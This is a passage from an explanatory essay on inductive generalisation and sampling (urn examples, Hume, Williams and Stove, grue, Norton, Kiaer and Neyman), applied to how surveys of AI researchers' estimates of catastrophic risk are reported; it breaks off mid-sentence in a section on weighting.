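# Representativeness and sample size in inductive generalisation, and surveys of expert opinion about advanced AI

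## How does an argument from a sample to a whole group work?

An inductive generalisation is an argument that draws a conclusion about a whole group from a sample of its members. Pollsters use one to infer the views of an electorate from a thousand voters, and factory inspectors use one to judge a batch from a few dozen parts. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has run surveys asking artificial intelligence researchers when machines will be able to do people's jobs and how likely the technology is to end in disaster. Newspapers and politicians generalise in the same way when they report the answers as the view of AI experts in general.

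Such an argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. It is strong or weak, never valid in the logician's sense, and its strength depends on how many members somebody examined and on how those members, and not others, came into view. Its form is short:

> A proportion Q of the observed Fs are G.
> Therefore, about Q of all Fs are G.

F is the group, G is the feature of interest, and Q can be any share from none to all. When every observed F is G, people are tempted to draw the bolder conclusion that all Fs are G. *Enumerative Induction* treats this universal version as the simplest inductive inference, and as unfairly mistrusted. A single exception refutes it, whereas the claim that about Q of Fs are G can be true despite many exceptions. However, somebody has to decide how far the true share can be from Q and still count as "about Q".

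The form of an argument from a sample does little to determine how strong the argument is. In LibreTexts' *Generalizing from a Sample*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Dowden, a cook opens three cans of tomato sauce, finds two spoiled, and concludes that two thirds of that brand's cans on the shop's shelf are bad. The cook's argument has the same form as one based on a national opinion poll.

### One urn, three ways of drawing

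An urn holds 10,000 balls, 6,000 black and 4,000 white. A woman who does not know these numbers wants to find the share that are black.

She stirs the urn thoroughly, draws 400 balls and counts 244 black ones, which is 61%. She concludes that about 61% of the balls in the urn are black, which is off by one percentage point. Luck played only a small part, because the share in 400 random draws falls within five points of the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever the true share is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*.

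Now suppose she stirs just as thoroughly but draws only four balls. Her sample can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% black, so it cannot match the true figure of 60%. She gets one black and three white, and concludes that about a quarter of the urn is black. Her sampling was fair, and her result was not unusual. The chance of drawing at most one black ball among four is 0.4⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or about 0.18, so nearly one in five such samples would lead her to believe that white balls outnumber black ones.

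For the last case, suppose that somebody filled the urn carelessly, nobody stirred it, and she can reach only the top 2,000 balls, of which 500 are black. The other 5,500 black balls lie further down. She draws 400 balls blindly from the part she can reach, counts 104 black, and concludes that about 26% of the urn is black. Her 400 draws are as dependable as they were in the stirred urn, but only for estimating the share of black balls in the top layer, not in the whole urn.

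Both failures gave roughly the same false answer, a quarter black, but drawing more balls would tend to correct only the one from the stirred urn. As she goes from four balls to 40 to 400 there, her figure will tend to settle near the true 60%. If she keeps drawing from the top layer instead, it settles near 25%, and reaches exactly 25% when she has taken out every ball within reach. The error is then 35 points, and none of it is due to chance. Extra balls would help her only if they came from lower down, which means changing how she draws.

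### Names for the parts

Survey researchers have a fixed vocabulary for all this, and the urn supplies an example of each term.

| Term | Meaning | In the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The whole group about which somebody draws a conclusion | All 10,000 balls |
| Sampling frame | The list from which researchers actually draw or invite people | The balls within reach; in the unstirred urn, the top 2,000 |
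| Sample | The members that researchers examine | The 400 balls, or the four |
| Estimate | The figure for the target population that researchers work out from the sample | 61%, 25% or 26% black |
| Sampling error | The chance difference between a random sample and its population, which shrinks as the sample grows | The one point between 61% and the true 60% |
| Selection bias | Error that arises because being in the sample is related to the thing measured | The 35 points between the top layer and the whole urn |

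Real frames go wrong in much the same way as the short arm did. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Survey Quality in Today's Complex Environment*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), give the example of American landline telephones. In the 1980s and 1990s, a frame of landline numbers covered most households. Then millions of people kept only a mobile phone, and pollsters who continued to use the same frame could reach a far smaller share of the country.

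A frame with gaps does not always bias the sample. If the top 2,000 balls had happened to be 60% black, like the urn as a whole, the woman's short arm would not have mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this in its definition of a random sample, which requires only a random draw from a part of the population where the feature is almost exactly as common as in the whole. Its example is registered voters who answer the telephone between seven and nine on a midweek evening. Pollsters can check whether these voters are representative by polling a large number of them just after an election and comparing their votes with the official count. The woman at the urn has no such count, so she cannot tell from her 400 balls whether the layer they came from resembles the rest.

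The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll ordinarily covers only sampling error, which Baker and colleagues call one component of a survey's total error. AAPOR adds in its standard definitions that pollsters can calculate sampling error fairly easily, but that other effects, such as that of question wording, are harder to estimate. Readers therefore get a precise figure for the error that is easiest to compute, which may not be the largest.

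### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

Logic textbooks treat the two failed draws as fallacies, hasty generalisation and biased generalisation, but they do not all distinguish them in the same way. LibreTexts uses "hasty" for Jessica, who decides that most Americans own an electric hair dryer because most of her friends do. Her main mistake is surely whom she looked at, and looking at a thousand similar friends would not fix it. Logically Fallacious' *Biased Sample Fallacy* makes a more useful distinction, calling a generalisation hasty if it rests on a random sample that is too small and biased if it rests on a sample from a select group. By that standard, the four balls from the stirred urn make a hasty generalisation and the 400 from the top layer make a biased one. Many everyday arguments rest on samples that are both too small and drawn from a select group.

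The sample size needed depends on how much the members of the group differ. Fallacy Files' *Unrepresentative Sample* gives the example of a jar of marbles already known to be all one colour, where a single marble is enough. Where colours vary, a tiny sample can still match the whole by luck. In Dowden's chapter, a jar holds 888 jelly beans, half black and half white, and two beans, one of each colour, represent it perfectly. But only someone who already knew what was in the jar could tell that they were a good sample.

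Adding cases helps when a sample is too small, because random errors fall on both sides of the truth. One handful of balls may have too many black ones and another too few, and these errors largely cancel as more handfuls are drawn. (This assumes that observed balls are evidence about unobserved ones, which philosophers have disputed since David Hume.) A biased selection method pushes every handful in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. Palomar College's *Uncharacteristic Sample* gives the example of someone who examines thousands of cars in San Diego to learn about cars throughout the United States. San Diego has no harsh winters and no salt on its roads, so examining more cars there wouldn't show how those conditions affect cars elsewhere.

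### From a questionnaire to "AI researchers think"

Nobody can sample the future of AI, so governments that have to plan for it turn to people who know the technology well. In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger cited a survey of AI researchers when he argued in the House of Lords for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. He said that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry" (Hansard, 2026). Five days later Baroness Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive, and Lord Leong answered that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Journalists like such figures because they reduce a long technical dispute to something anyone can react to. By September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers'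 odds of catastrophe had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public. There is a decent reason to ask AI experts. One large survey said, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that their familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts them in a good position to make "educated guesses".

That survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), is the source of the claim, widely repeated in various forms, that AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024) is typical. The wording implies that a whole profession shares one estimate. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 5% is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. A hundred people would have a median of 5% if they all answered 5%, but also if they disagreed widely, with 49 answering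 0%, two answering 5% and 49 answering 50%.

To get from completed questionnaires to a conclusion about humanity's prospects, a reader has to take four steps:

1. from the recorded answers to what the respondents think;
2. from the respondents to all those invited;
3. from those invited to experts in general;
4. from expert opinion to the world.

Researchers directly observe only the number that each respondent typed into a box. The respondent may have held that view for years or made it up on the spot, and might have given a different number if the question had been worded differently. Survey researchers use the term "framing effect" for a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. AI Impacts asked its question in several versions partly to check for this. One version asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of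 the human species", so a respondent who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines could give a high answer without expecting anyone to die. A headline that mentions only "extinction" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

People invited to take a survey can decline. The share who reply is the response rate, and a low one leaves room for nonresponse bias, which arises when those who reply differ from those who do not. AAPOR adds that the difference must be related to the subject of the survey. Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a questionnaire about its dangers, or they might be tired of the topic and less willing. These two possibilities would bias the result in opposite directions, and the number of replies cannot show which one happened.

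Even if everyone invited to a survey replied, the answers would cover only the people on the invitation list. ESPAI's list consists of people who have published at leading AI venues, so it leaves out, for example, an engineer at an AI company who never publishes. If the people left out hold different views, the result is coverage error, as in the urn example. The error is harder to detect here because there is no register of AI experts and no agreed definition of "expert". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as heavily cited computer scientists and technical staff at AI companies. Two flawless surveys could still disagree because their organisers defined the population differently.

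The last step, from opinion to the world, is not a generalisation from a sample, because the survey samples researchers' opinions and not future outcomes. Even if every AI expert alive gave a sincere and well-considered reply, which would complete steps one to three, the probability of extinction might still be much higher or lower than 5%. Headline writers often take this last step without noticing. Semafor's headline kept the words "Researchers think", but the one that OODA Loop reproduced was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists", which puts the claim about the world first and its source last.

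The survey paper points out, as OODA Loop also reports, that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Katja Grace, who co-wrote it, put less weight on the exact percentage than on the general belief that the risk is "non-minuscule". This weaker conclusion is safer because it could still hold despite a fair amount of error in the first three steps. But it is still a conclusion about what researchers believe. To draw a conclusion about the risk itself, a reader needs some reason to think that researchers' beliefs on such matters tend to be accurate, and more surveys of those beliefs cannot provide one.

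## Why should observed cases tell us anything about unobserved ones?

The woman who drew 400 balls from the stirred urn reached a conclusion about all 10,000, although she never saw the other 9,600. Logically, every ball she left behind could have been white. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what reason anyone has for taking such a step. In one of his examples, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread that looked like it has done so before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume thought that only two kinds of argument could support this expectation, and that both fail. The first is a proof from pure reason, which fails because people can imagine without contradiction that the next loaf will poison them. The second is an argument from experience, that nature will go on being regular because it has been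 so far. This assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the point at issue. Hume concluded that people generalise out of habit, though he did not tell them to stop.

Hume ruled out a proof from pure reason that nature will stay regular, and an argument from experience that it probably will. Donald Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove, in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), thought that he had missed a possibility. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* identifies it as an argument from pure reason to a conclusion that is only probable.

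### Counting the possible samples

Williams and Stove's argument has three steps:

1. Most large subsets of any finite population nearly match it.
2. This sample is a large subset of its population.
3. So this sample probably matches its population.

A sample matches if its share of Gs is within a chosen margin of the population's share. Step 1 is mathematical, and *An Argument By Stove* illustrates it with 100 balls, of which 95 are white and five are black. Here a sample matches if its white share is within five percentage points of 95%. A sample of ten fails to match only if it includes two or more black balls, and about 92% of all possible samples of ten match. A sample of 30 fails only if it includes at least four black balls, so about 97% match. A sample of 50 always matches, because even with all five black balls it would be 90% white.

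Now take a population of which half are G, samples of 1,000, and a margin of three points. A sample matches if it contains between 470 and 530 Gs. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, gives an approximation for the share of samples that match, where m is the sample's size, p is the population's true share of Gs and ε is the margin:

> share that match ≈ (2/√π) ∫₀^γ e^(−t²) dt, where γ = ε √(m / 2p(1 − p))

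Here γ is 0.03 × √(1,000 / 0.5), or about 1.34, and the formula gives 94%. An exact count that includes both 470 and 530 gives 94.6%. So about 95% of all possible samples of 1,000 lie within three percentage points of the true proportion.

The share of matching samples is lowest when the population is evenly split. If 90% of the population were G, more than 99% of the samples would match. The formula does not include the size of the population, because it assumes a population much larger than the sample. In a smaller population the share of matching samples is higher. With 2,000 members it is about 99%, since each sample then contains half the population. We can therefore use the 95% figure without knowing whether a group has fifty thousand members or fifty million.

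Williams used the proportional syllogism to get from "most samples match their population" to "this one probably does". Campbell and Franklin (2004), who defend the argument in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, explain it with a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. A person who is about to draw one ball, and who knows nothing else relevant, should be 99% confident that it will be red. Williams then imagined a far larger barrel, the hyper-population, which holds every possible sample of a given size. Collecting 1,000 ravens is like drawing one sample from this barrel, and the great majority of those samples match the raven population. If a sample resembles its population, the population also resembles the sample, so a person who finds that 95% of 1,000 ravens are black can be confident that roughly 95% of all ravens are. The argument does not assume that nature is uniform, so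 Hume's charge of circularity does not seem to apply.

### From most samples to this one

Even critics of Williams and Stove accept the mathematics. They object to the inference from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher with the objection that a method can be right most of the time and still give some results that we should not believe. Suppose a supplier sells large urns in which half the balls are black, except for one urn in every 100,000, in which 56% are. A buyer who knows this draws 1,000 balls from an urn and counts 560 black. About 95% of samples closely match their urn, whichever kind of urn it is. But this sample almost certainly does not, because the odds are about 73 to 1 that the buyer has an ordinary urn and an unusual sample.

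To work that out, the buyer needed to know how common each kind of urn was before drawing anything. Statisticians call this a prior probability. A buyer who knew nothing about the supplier could treat every possible share of black balls as equally likely, and would then get roughly the answer Williams wanted. But that extra assumption about urns does not follow from counting samples. Campbell and Franklin allow background knowledge to give a reason to distrust a sample, and they would presumably count the supplier's record as such knowledge. However, a buyer with no record to consult would still need a prior probability.

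Reviewers of both books more often complained about fair sampling. Even if most possible samples match the population, that tells people little about their own sample if the way they got it was tied to the outcome. As Peden points out, a biased method might never produce a matching sample, even when nearly all possible samples match. The woman who could reach only the top layer of her urn was in this position. Marcus Giaquinto, reviewing Stove's book, imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places, are hard to spot, and look like other birds when seen. Observers would then tend to get a sample with too high a proportion of black ravens, however large the sample.

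Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, argued that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's thesis survives once that assumption is made explicit. M. B. Brown had already given a reason in another review, arguing that any evidence that people gather their observations fairly would itself be inductive. Indurkhya gave the example of a sealed room known to contain a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, takes it back, and passes out another. After 3,000 rounds, 95% of the balls passed out have been black. Indurkhya thought no rational person would conclude much about the million balls, since the person inside might be using just one black ball and one white one.

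Campbell and Franklin reply that critics who demand proof of random selection are asking for too much. Nobody needs such proof before betting on red with the barrel of 99 red balls. Suppose the balls are numbered and somebody always takes number 85. This method is about as far from random as possible, since it produces the same ball every time. Yet red remains a good bet unless there is some reason to think that number 85 is not red. The same holds if a dog fetches the ball. If people know that someone has trained the dog to avoid red balls, red is no longer a good bet, but the mere possibility of such training should not worry them, because someone could equally well have trained it to avoid blue or yellow ones. Williams called the demand to know that a sample is unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory" because, as he saw it, only someone who already knew the make-up of the population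 could meet it, and that person would not need a sample. On this view, the inference requires only that people have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative.

Campbell and Franklin also argue from parity. A defender of random sampling has to reason that most large samples drawn at random match the population, that this is such a sample, and that it therefore probably matches. If that inference is good, they say, it should be just as good without the words "drawn at random". But the defender's "most" means most of the samples that a random method would produce if used repeatedly, whereas Williams's means most of the possible samples, many of which there may be no way to draw.

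*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives the example of a tube that holds 100 balls in single file, 99 white and one black. A woman is going to take the ball at end A. Her choice is not random, but she knows that whoever loaded the tube picked the black ball's position by drawing a number from a hat, so she can be 99% confident of getting a white one. The choice of position can be entirely predictable and still be fair with respect to colour, provided that position and colour are unconnected. This also weakens the objection that no sample can include the future, because an investigator who can observe only the earliest cases may still have a fair sample if the date of a case is unconnected with the property being studied.

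The woman at the tube knows about the hat, but Campbell and Franklin want the inference to hold even for people who have no such knowledge. *An Argument By Stove* questions whether it can. Its example is a philosophy professor who lands on the planet Yog, home to more than a million birds, and collects 250,000 of them. She knows nothing about how Yog's birds vary. To treat a matching sample as at least as likely as a misleading one, she has to rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no more reason to expect one than another. But she can also imagine a demon who has secretly arranged for her sample to mislead her. If she applies the same rule to whether this demon exists, she gets a probability of one half, so her confidence in the sample can be no higher than 50%.

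Campbell and Franklin's general answer to such stories is that mere possibilities are countless and cancel each other out. This is plausible for the dogs, whose imagined trainers favour no particular colour. It is less convincing for the demon. The possibility that would cancel it is another demon who wants to give the professor an accurate sample, and the professor has no way to decide how many of each to imagine.

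Campbell and Franklin may be right about cases where there is no reason for suspicion, but they accept that a reason for suspicion weakens the inference. If 1,000 birds of a new species are all orange, but come from a valley where every bird is orange, they are weak evidence about the species' colour elsewhere. Campbell and Franklin also agree that nobody should conclude much from the sealed room, because the set-up looks like a trick. The reason for doubt need not be definite, but it must be more than a bare possibility. For example, farmers comparing two varieties of a crop worry that one half of a field may be more fertile than the other, but they don't worry about the colour of the seed packets.

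This concession matters a great deal for surveys of people. Campbell and Franklin contrast an opinion poll with a measurement of the specific gravity of a new substance. Physicists have no reason to repeat the measurement in different parts of the world, whereas pollsters have learned that one suburb may vote quite differently from the next. Even a researcher who knows nothing about musical taste knows that opinions on cultural matters vary by place and social group, and Campbell and Franklin think that this is enough reason to control who gets into the sample. So in a survey of opinion, researchers usually can't presume that a large sample matches its population, even before the first interview. They can then conclude from the counting argument only that they should be less confident, not how much less or in which direction the sample is likely to err.

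The rule also has the awkward consequence that someone who never asks how a sample was obtained will have fewer reasons to doubt it than someone who does. Campbell and Franklin can answer that probability is always relative to what a person knows, so both people may be reasonable, but that answer is little help to anyone who has to act on the result.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem that would remain even if everybody agreed about fair sampling. He invented the word "grue". *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or if it is blue and not examined before T. If T is the start of 2100, and people have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green, then all 1,000 are also grue.

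Most large subsets of the world's emeralds match the whole in their share of grue stones, just as they do in their share of green ones, because the mathematics is the same for any property. Williams's argument therefore supports the conclusion that nearly all emeralds are grue as well as it supports the conclusion that nearly all are green. These conclusions cannot both be true if most emeralds are still unexamined in 2100, because the unexamined ones are grue only if they are blue. Peden notes that David Armstrong raised this difficulty for Williams, and that Stove avoided it only by excluding words like "grue" without explaining why.

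Excluding "grue" because it doesn't name a natural kind relies on what science has discovered about the world, which Williams's argument was supposed to do without. The philosopher W. V. Quine said that "green" does name a natural kind, a more careful version of the reply that "grue" is an artificial word and "green" is not. Norton answers that there is no general account of natural kinds, and that scientists find out which kinds are natural by looking at the central terms of their current theories.

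Words like "grue" can also be defined by place instead of time. Indurkhya generalised the problem to any sample drawn only from one part, fixed in advance, of the range a population covers. Suppose somebody observes 1,000 ravens in Australia and all are black. Call a raven "blite" if it is black and lives in Australia, or white and lives anywhere else. All 1,000 are also blite. However many more black ravens are observed in Australia, the sample will fit "all ravens are blite" and "all ravens are black" equally well. Observing even one raven in Norway would help to decide between the two claims.

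According to Campbell and Franklin, Indurkhya concluded from such considerations that generalising about ravens between 8000 BC and AD 12,000 would require a sample spread evenly across those 20,000 years, which nobody can collect. Campbell and Franklin see no justification for this requirement. They argue that pure reason gives no grounds for thinking that a sample from one place or period is less representative than a scattered one. Experience has shown that some populations, such as swans and voters, do vary by place or period, but also that grass is generally green and snow white wherever people have looked. This experience is a sensible guide to when researchers should worry about location. However, it does not solve the grue problem, because all of it dates from before 2100 and fits a grue-like description of grass as well as the ordinary one.

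### One sample of bismuth

Norton thinks that philosophers have wrongly looked for the justification in the form of the argument. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, but nobody should trust the second. John Stuart Mill raised the same puzzle in the nineteenth century when he asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general claim while thousands sometimes are not. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates his question with the passengers on a bus. If one passenger is moving north, we can infer that the others are too, but we can't infer from one passenger's being born on a prime-numbered day of the month that the others were.

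Norton answers that facts about the subject determine how far people can generalise. Samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, so a chemist who has measured one sample can expect the others to match. No such fact holds for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its material postulate. Such facts hold only within particular fields, so he sums up his view in the slogan "All induction is local". His view also offers a way to deal with grue. A mineralogist can prefer "green" to "grue" because an emerald's colour depends on what the stone is made of, not on when somebody first looks at it.

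Norton does not think that a general rule could take the place of particular facts. For example, a rule that people may generalise only about uniform groups would have to specify which respects matter, because no group is uniform in every respect. Even pieces of bismuth differ in shape and location. Norton argues that nobody can specify the relevant respects without either mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax or going in a circle by taking "uniform" to mean "such that generalising works".

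On this account, the number of cases a researcher needs depends heavily on the subject. Peden, who defends Norton's theory, observes that people can usually generalise safely from one instance of an element to all instances, but not from one person's psychology to everybody's. Samples of an element are uniform, so one well-conducted test settles the melting point of bismuth. No known fact links people's opinions in this way, so a thousand interviews in a single suburb may not settle what the country thinks.

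The chemist relies on more than a single observation, though. Peden notes that it took generations of chemists to establish that elements are generally uniform in their melting points. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume similarly allowed that one careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause, if the experimenter has removed every irrelevant circumstance. He explained that the experimenter also relies on the principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which "millions" of experiments support.

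An obvious objection to Norton is that if chemists learned from experience that elements are uniform, they must have generalised to do so, and that generalisation needed its own licensing fact. Norton maintains that Hume's problem arises only for theories that try to justify a universal rule, and that his theory has no such rule. It is still disputed whether tracing each licence back to earlier ones solves Hume's problem or only postpones it, and most of Norton's critics have focused on this question.

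The philosopher Richard Dawid raised a different objection, using a case in which no fact seems to license the induction. He borrowed one of Norton's thought experiments, in which someone places a tiny mass on top of a perfectly smooth dome. If the dome has the right shape, Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. In Peden's version of the challenge, experimenters run 20,000 trials, and every time the mass slides off after 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same on the next trial, yet physics provides no local fact to support that expectation.

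Peden solves this by using Williams's counting as the local fact. As long as the total number of trials is finite, more than 99% of the possible sets of 20,000 trials match the whole to within one percentage point. In Norton's theory, this fact can license the generalisation, just as the uniformity of elements licenses the one about bismuth. Peden does not offer this as an answer to Hume. He assumes that the experimenters already know that "slides after 16.8 seconds" is an ordinary property and not a grue-like one, and that they have no evidence of bias, such as an assistant who records only the trials that fit the pattern.

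Followers of Williams and followers of Norton can agree about that assistant, despite disagreeing about Hume. Under both theories, an inference from a sample doesn't require proof that the sample is random, but evidence that the sample is biased defeats it. In Peden's plainest example, a person wants to know how much silicon there is in the sand on a beach and collects 20,000 grains through a filter known to favour grains with little silicon. Nearly all possible samples of that size would be within a percentage point of the truth, but the person can't rely on this because they know how the filter selects grains.

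## What makes a sample representative?

Most people would call those 20,000 filtered grains an unrepresentative sample of the beach. They would find it harder to agree on what a representative sample is. In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published a series of papers on how writers use the phrase in everyday prose, in science and in statistics itself. They found nine meanings, all of them common, according to *Statistics and language*. Five of them matter here:

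- **A miniature of the population.** Each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the whole.
- **The absence of selective forces.** Nothing about the members made some of them likelier than others to get in.
- **Typical cases.** The sample consists of average or ideal examples.
- **Coverage.** Every relevant group has at least one member in the sample, in whatever proportions.
- **Good enough for a stated purpose.** A doctor who only wants to show that a drug can cause a rash needs a single patient who got one from it.

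A sample can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare coverage to Noah's Ark, which held every kind of animal but could not have shown how common each kind was. Choosing a typical case is difficult because somebody has to decide what is typical. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose one with few black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left the black residents out of their results.

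Kruskal and Mosteller also found writers using "representative" simply as praise, without evidence. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a recent example from the documentation of a machine-learning dataset, whose creators called it representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because they had sampled it from long Wikipedia passages.

In judging a survey, it matters most that the sample resembles the population on known features and that the way people got into it had nothing to do with what the survey measures. Anyone with the right population figures can check the resemblance from the sample itself, but checking the second condition requires knowing how the sample was selected. Neither condition guarantees the other. The four balls from the stirred urn were drawn faultlessly but resembled the urn badly, while Dowden's two jelly beans, one of each colour, resembled their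 jar perfectly however they were picked.

### Kiaer's miniature of Norway

Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, proposed in 1895 that statisticians could learn about a whole country without counting everyone in it. He called this the representative method. In a lecture of 1897, reissued with an English translation as *The Representative Method of Statistical Surveys* (1976), he said that the parts examined should together form a correct miniature of the whole. He also thought that selecting the sample on sound principles mattered far more than its size.

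Kiaer described two surveys that relied on quite different principles. For one, a study of incomes and wealth, officials copied census forms from 128 rural districts and 23 towns. They took only men aged 17, 22, 27 and so on whose names began with certain letters, which left 11,427 men. Kiaer reasoned that a man's initial had so little to do with his position in life that choosing by letter was as good as drawing lots.

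The other survey covered about 80,000 adults, for a parliamentary commission on disability and old-age insurance. Its organisers sorted rural districts by livelihood, such as farming, forestry or fishing, and picked some of each kind so that the mix would match the census. In Buskerud county they changed their first choice of districts because it would have included too many people from industrial ones. They told enumerators to follow a fixed route and to call on rich and poor households as well as middle-class ones. Kiaer worried that the enumerators would favour houses that were easy to reach, and he held some forms back so that he could add people from any occupation that was underrepresented.

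Some of Kiaer's colleagues at the International Statistical Institute thought the idea "dangerous", and critics complained that he had no theory to support it. Chasalow and Levy recount that he offered an analogy with two barrels, one small and one very large. If samples taken from every direction show that the two have practically the same contents, a fuller analysis of the small barrel should reveal what else is in the large one. Kiaer was arguing from features that somebody had checked to features that nobody had. He needed a reason to think that the unchecked features would follow the checked ones, and he could only point to his results.

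### Why Neyman preferred drawing lots

By 1926 the Institute had accepted sampling, and a report by its commission recommended two methods. One was random selection. The other was purposive selection, in which investigators pick groups that together match the population's known characteristics, much as Kiaer had done in his second survey.

The original sheets of Italy's 1921 census were going to be destroyed, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep about 15% of them for future research. They purposively selected 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven features closely matched the national figures. But Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, pointed out that the averages on other features often matched poorly. The spread of values around the average matched even less well, even for the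 seven features they had used to select the districts.

Neyman, a Polish statistician, traced the trouble to the assumption that makes purposive selection reliable, which is that the feature investigators want to estimate rises or falls in a straight line with the one they have matched. He used the complete Italian figures to plot each district's average income against its birth rate, one of the seven matched features, and found that the line was far from straight. He also objected to using a small number of large districts, which he compared to staking £100 on a single even bet. A gambler who makes a hundred bets of £1 can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than about £20.

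Neyman's alternative was stratified random sampling. Investigators use what they already know about the population to divide it into groups, called strata, and then draw at random within each one. For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman's colleagues grouped 123,383 small census districts into 113 strata and drew 1,621 of the districts. Stratifying ensures that the sample matches the population on the features that define the strata, and drawing at random protects against bias in other features.

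Neyman also applied the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample. He called a method representative if it lets investigators state a range for the true value and be wrong no more often than a rate they chose beforehand, say one time in a hundred, whatever the population's unknown properties. A particular sample may still be misleading, but investigators know the maximum rate at which that will happen. With purposive selection they know this only if their assumptions about the population hold, and Neyman thought only an extensive enquiry could test those assumptions.

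The draw must give every member of the frame a known chance of selection above zero, but the chances need not be equal. A sample drawn this way is called a probability sample. Arthur Bowley, the English statistician who did most to spread random sampling before Neyman, had asked for nearly equal chances. Neyman showed that for a fixed number of draws, the estimate is most precise when the number taken from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its members differ. If two strata are the same size and one has three times the standard deviation of the other, it should get three times as many draws. Alexander Tchuprow had derived the same rule about ten years earlier, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, but statisticians noticed his paper only after Neyman's had appeared.

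### Features that nobody has measured

A random draw can do what seven matched averages could not because a person's chance of selection is the same whatever that person is like. Suppose investigators draw n people at random from a population of N. Let z be any feature that can be put as a number, and let rᵢ be 1 if person i is in the sample and 0 if not. Everyone's chance of selection is n/N, so the sample's average of z, taken over all the draws that could have happened, is

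> E[(1/n) Σ rᵢzᵢ] = (1/n) Σ (n/N) zᵢ = (1/N) Σ zᵢ

The last expression is the population's average. The calculation doesn't depend on what z is, so the result holds for age, income, and opinions that nobody has thought to ask about.

However, it holds on average, and investigators usually draw only one sample. Frederick Stephan, an American statistician, remarked in 1939 that the long run gives "little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw". A larger sample makes poor draws rarer, and stratifying the sample rules some out.

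Matching, by contrast, makes a sample representative on other features only as far as they are correlated with the matched one. Beyond that, the result depends on how the investigator chose among the people who matched. In an example that Chasalow and Levy take from the older literature, someone wants to know the average length of people's right arms and already knows the lengths of their left ones. Choosing people whose left arms are close to the average will work very well, because the two lengths are so strongly correlated, but it would not help at all in estimating their savings. Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling, concluded that only a random sample entitles anyone to argue from the features they have tested to those they can't test.

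Investigators also cannot match a sample to the population on every feature. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in a typical opinion poll. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a team that tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used to train image-recognition software. The team could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in each category. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", a group trying to assemble delegates for all humanity has the same difficulty, and cannot decide whether a Uruguayan rancher represents ranchers, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

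Anyone who calls a sample representative must therefore say what population it represents and in which respect. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. Suppose an association with 10,000 members, half of them under 40, asks all of them whether its yearly conference should move online. Exactly half of each age group is in favour, but supporters care more about the matter, so 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of opponents. Each age group then sends in 750 replies in favour and 250 against. The 2,000 replies match the membership's age split exactly, but 75% of them favour the move, compared with 50% of all members.

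### Weighting

When a sample does not match the population, survey researchers often correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people more than others. Kiaer's income survey sampled 3.1% of adult men in the towns but only 1.54% in the countryside, so he doubled the rural figures before calculating national totals.

Suppose the same association asks its members about a second proposal, to raise the membership fee. This time younger members reply far more readily than older ones. A respondent's weight is

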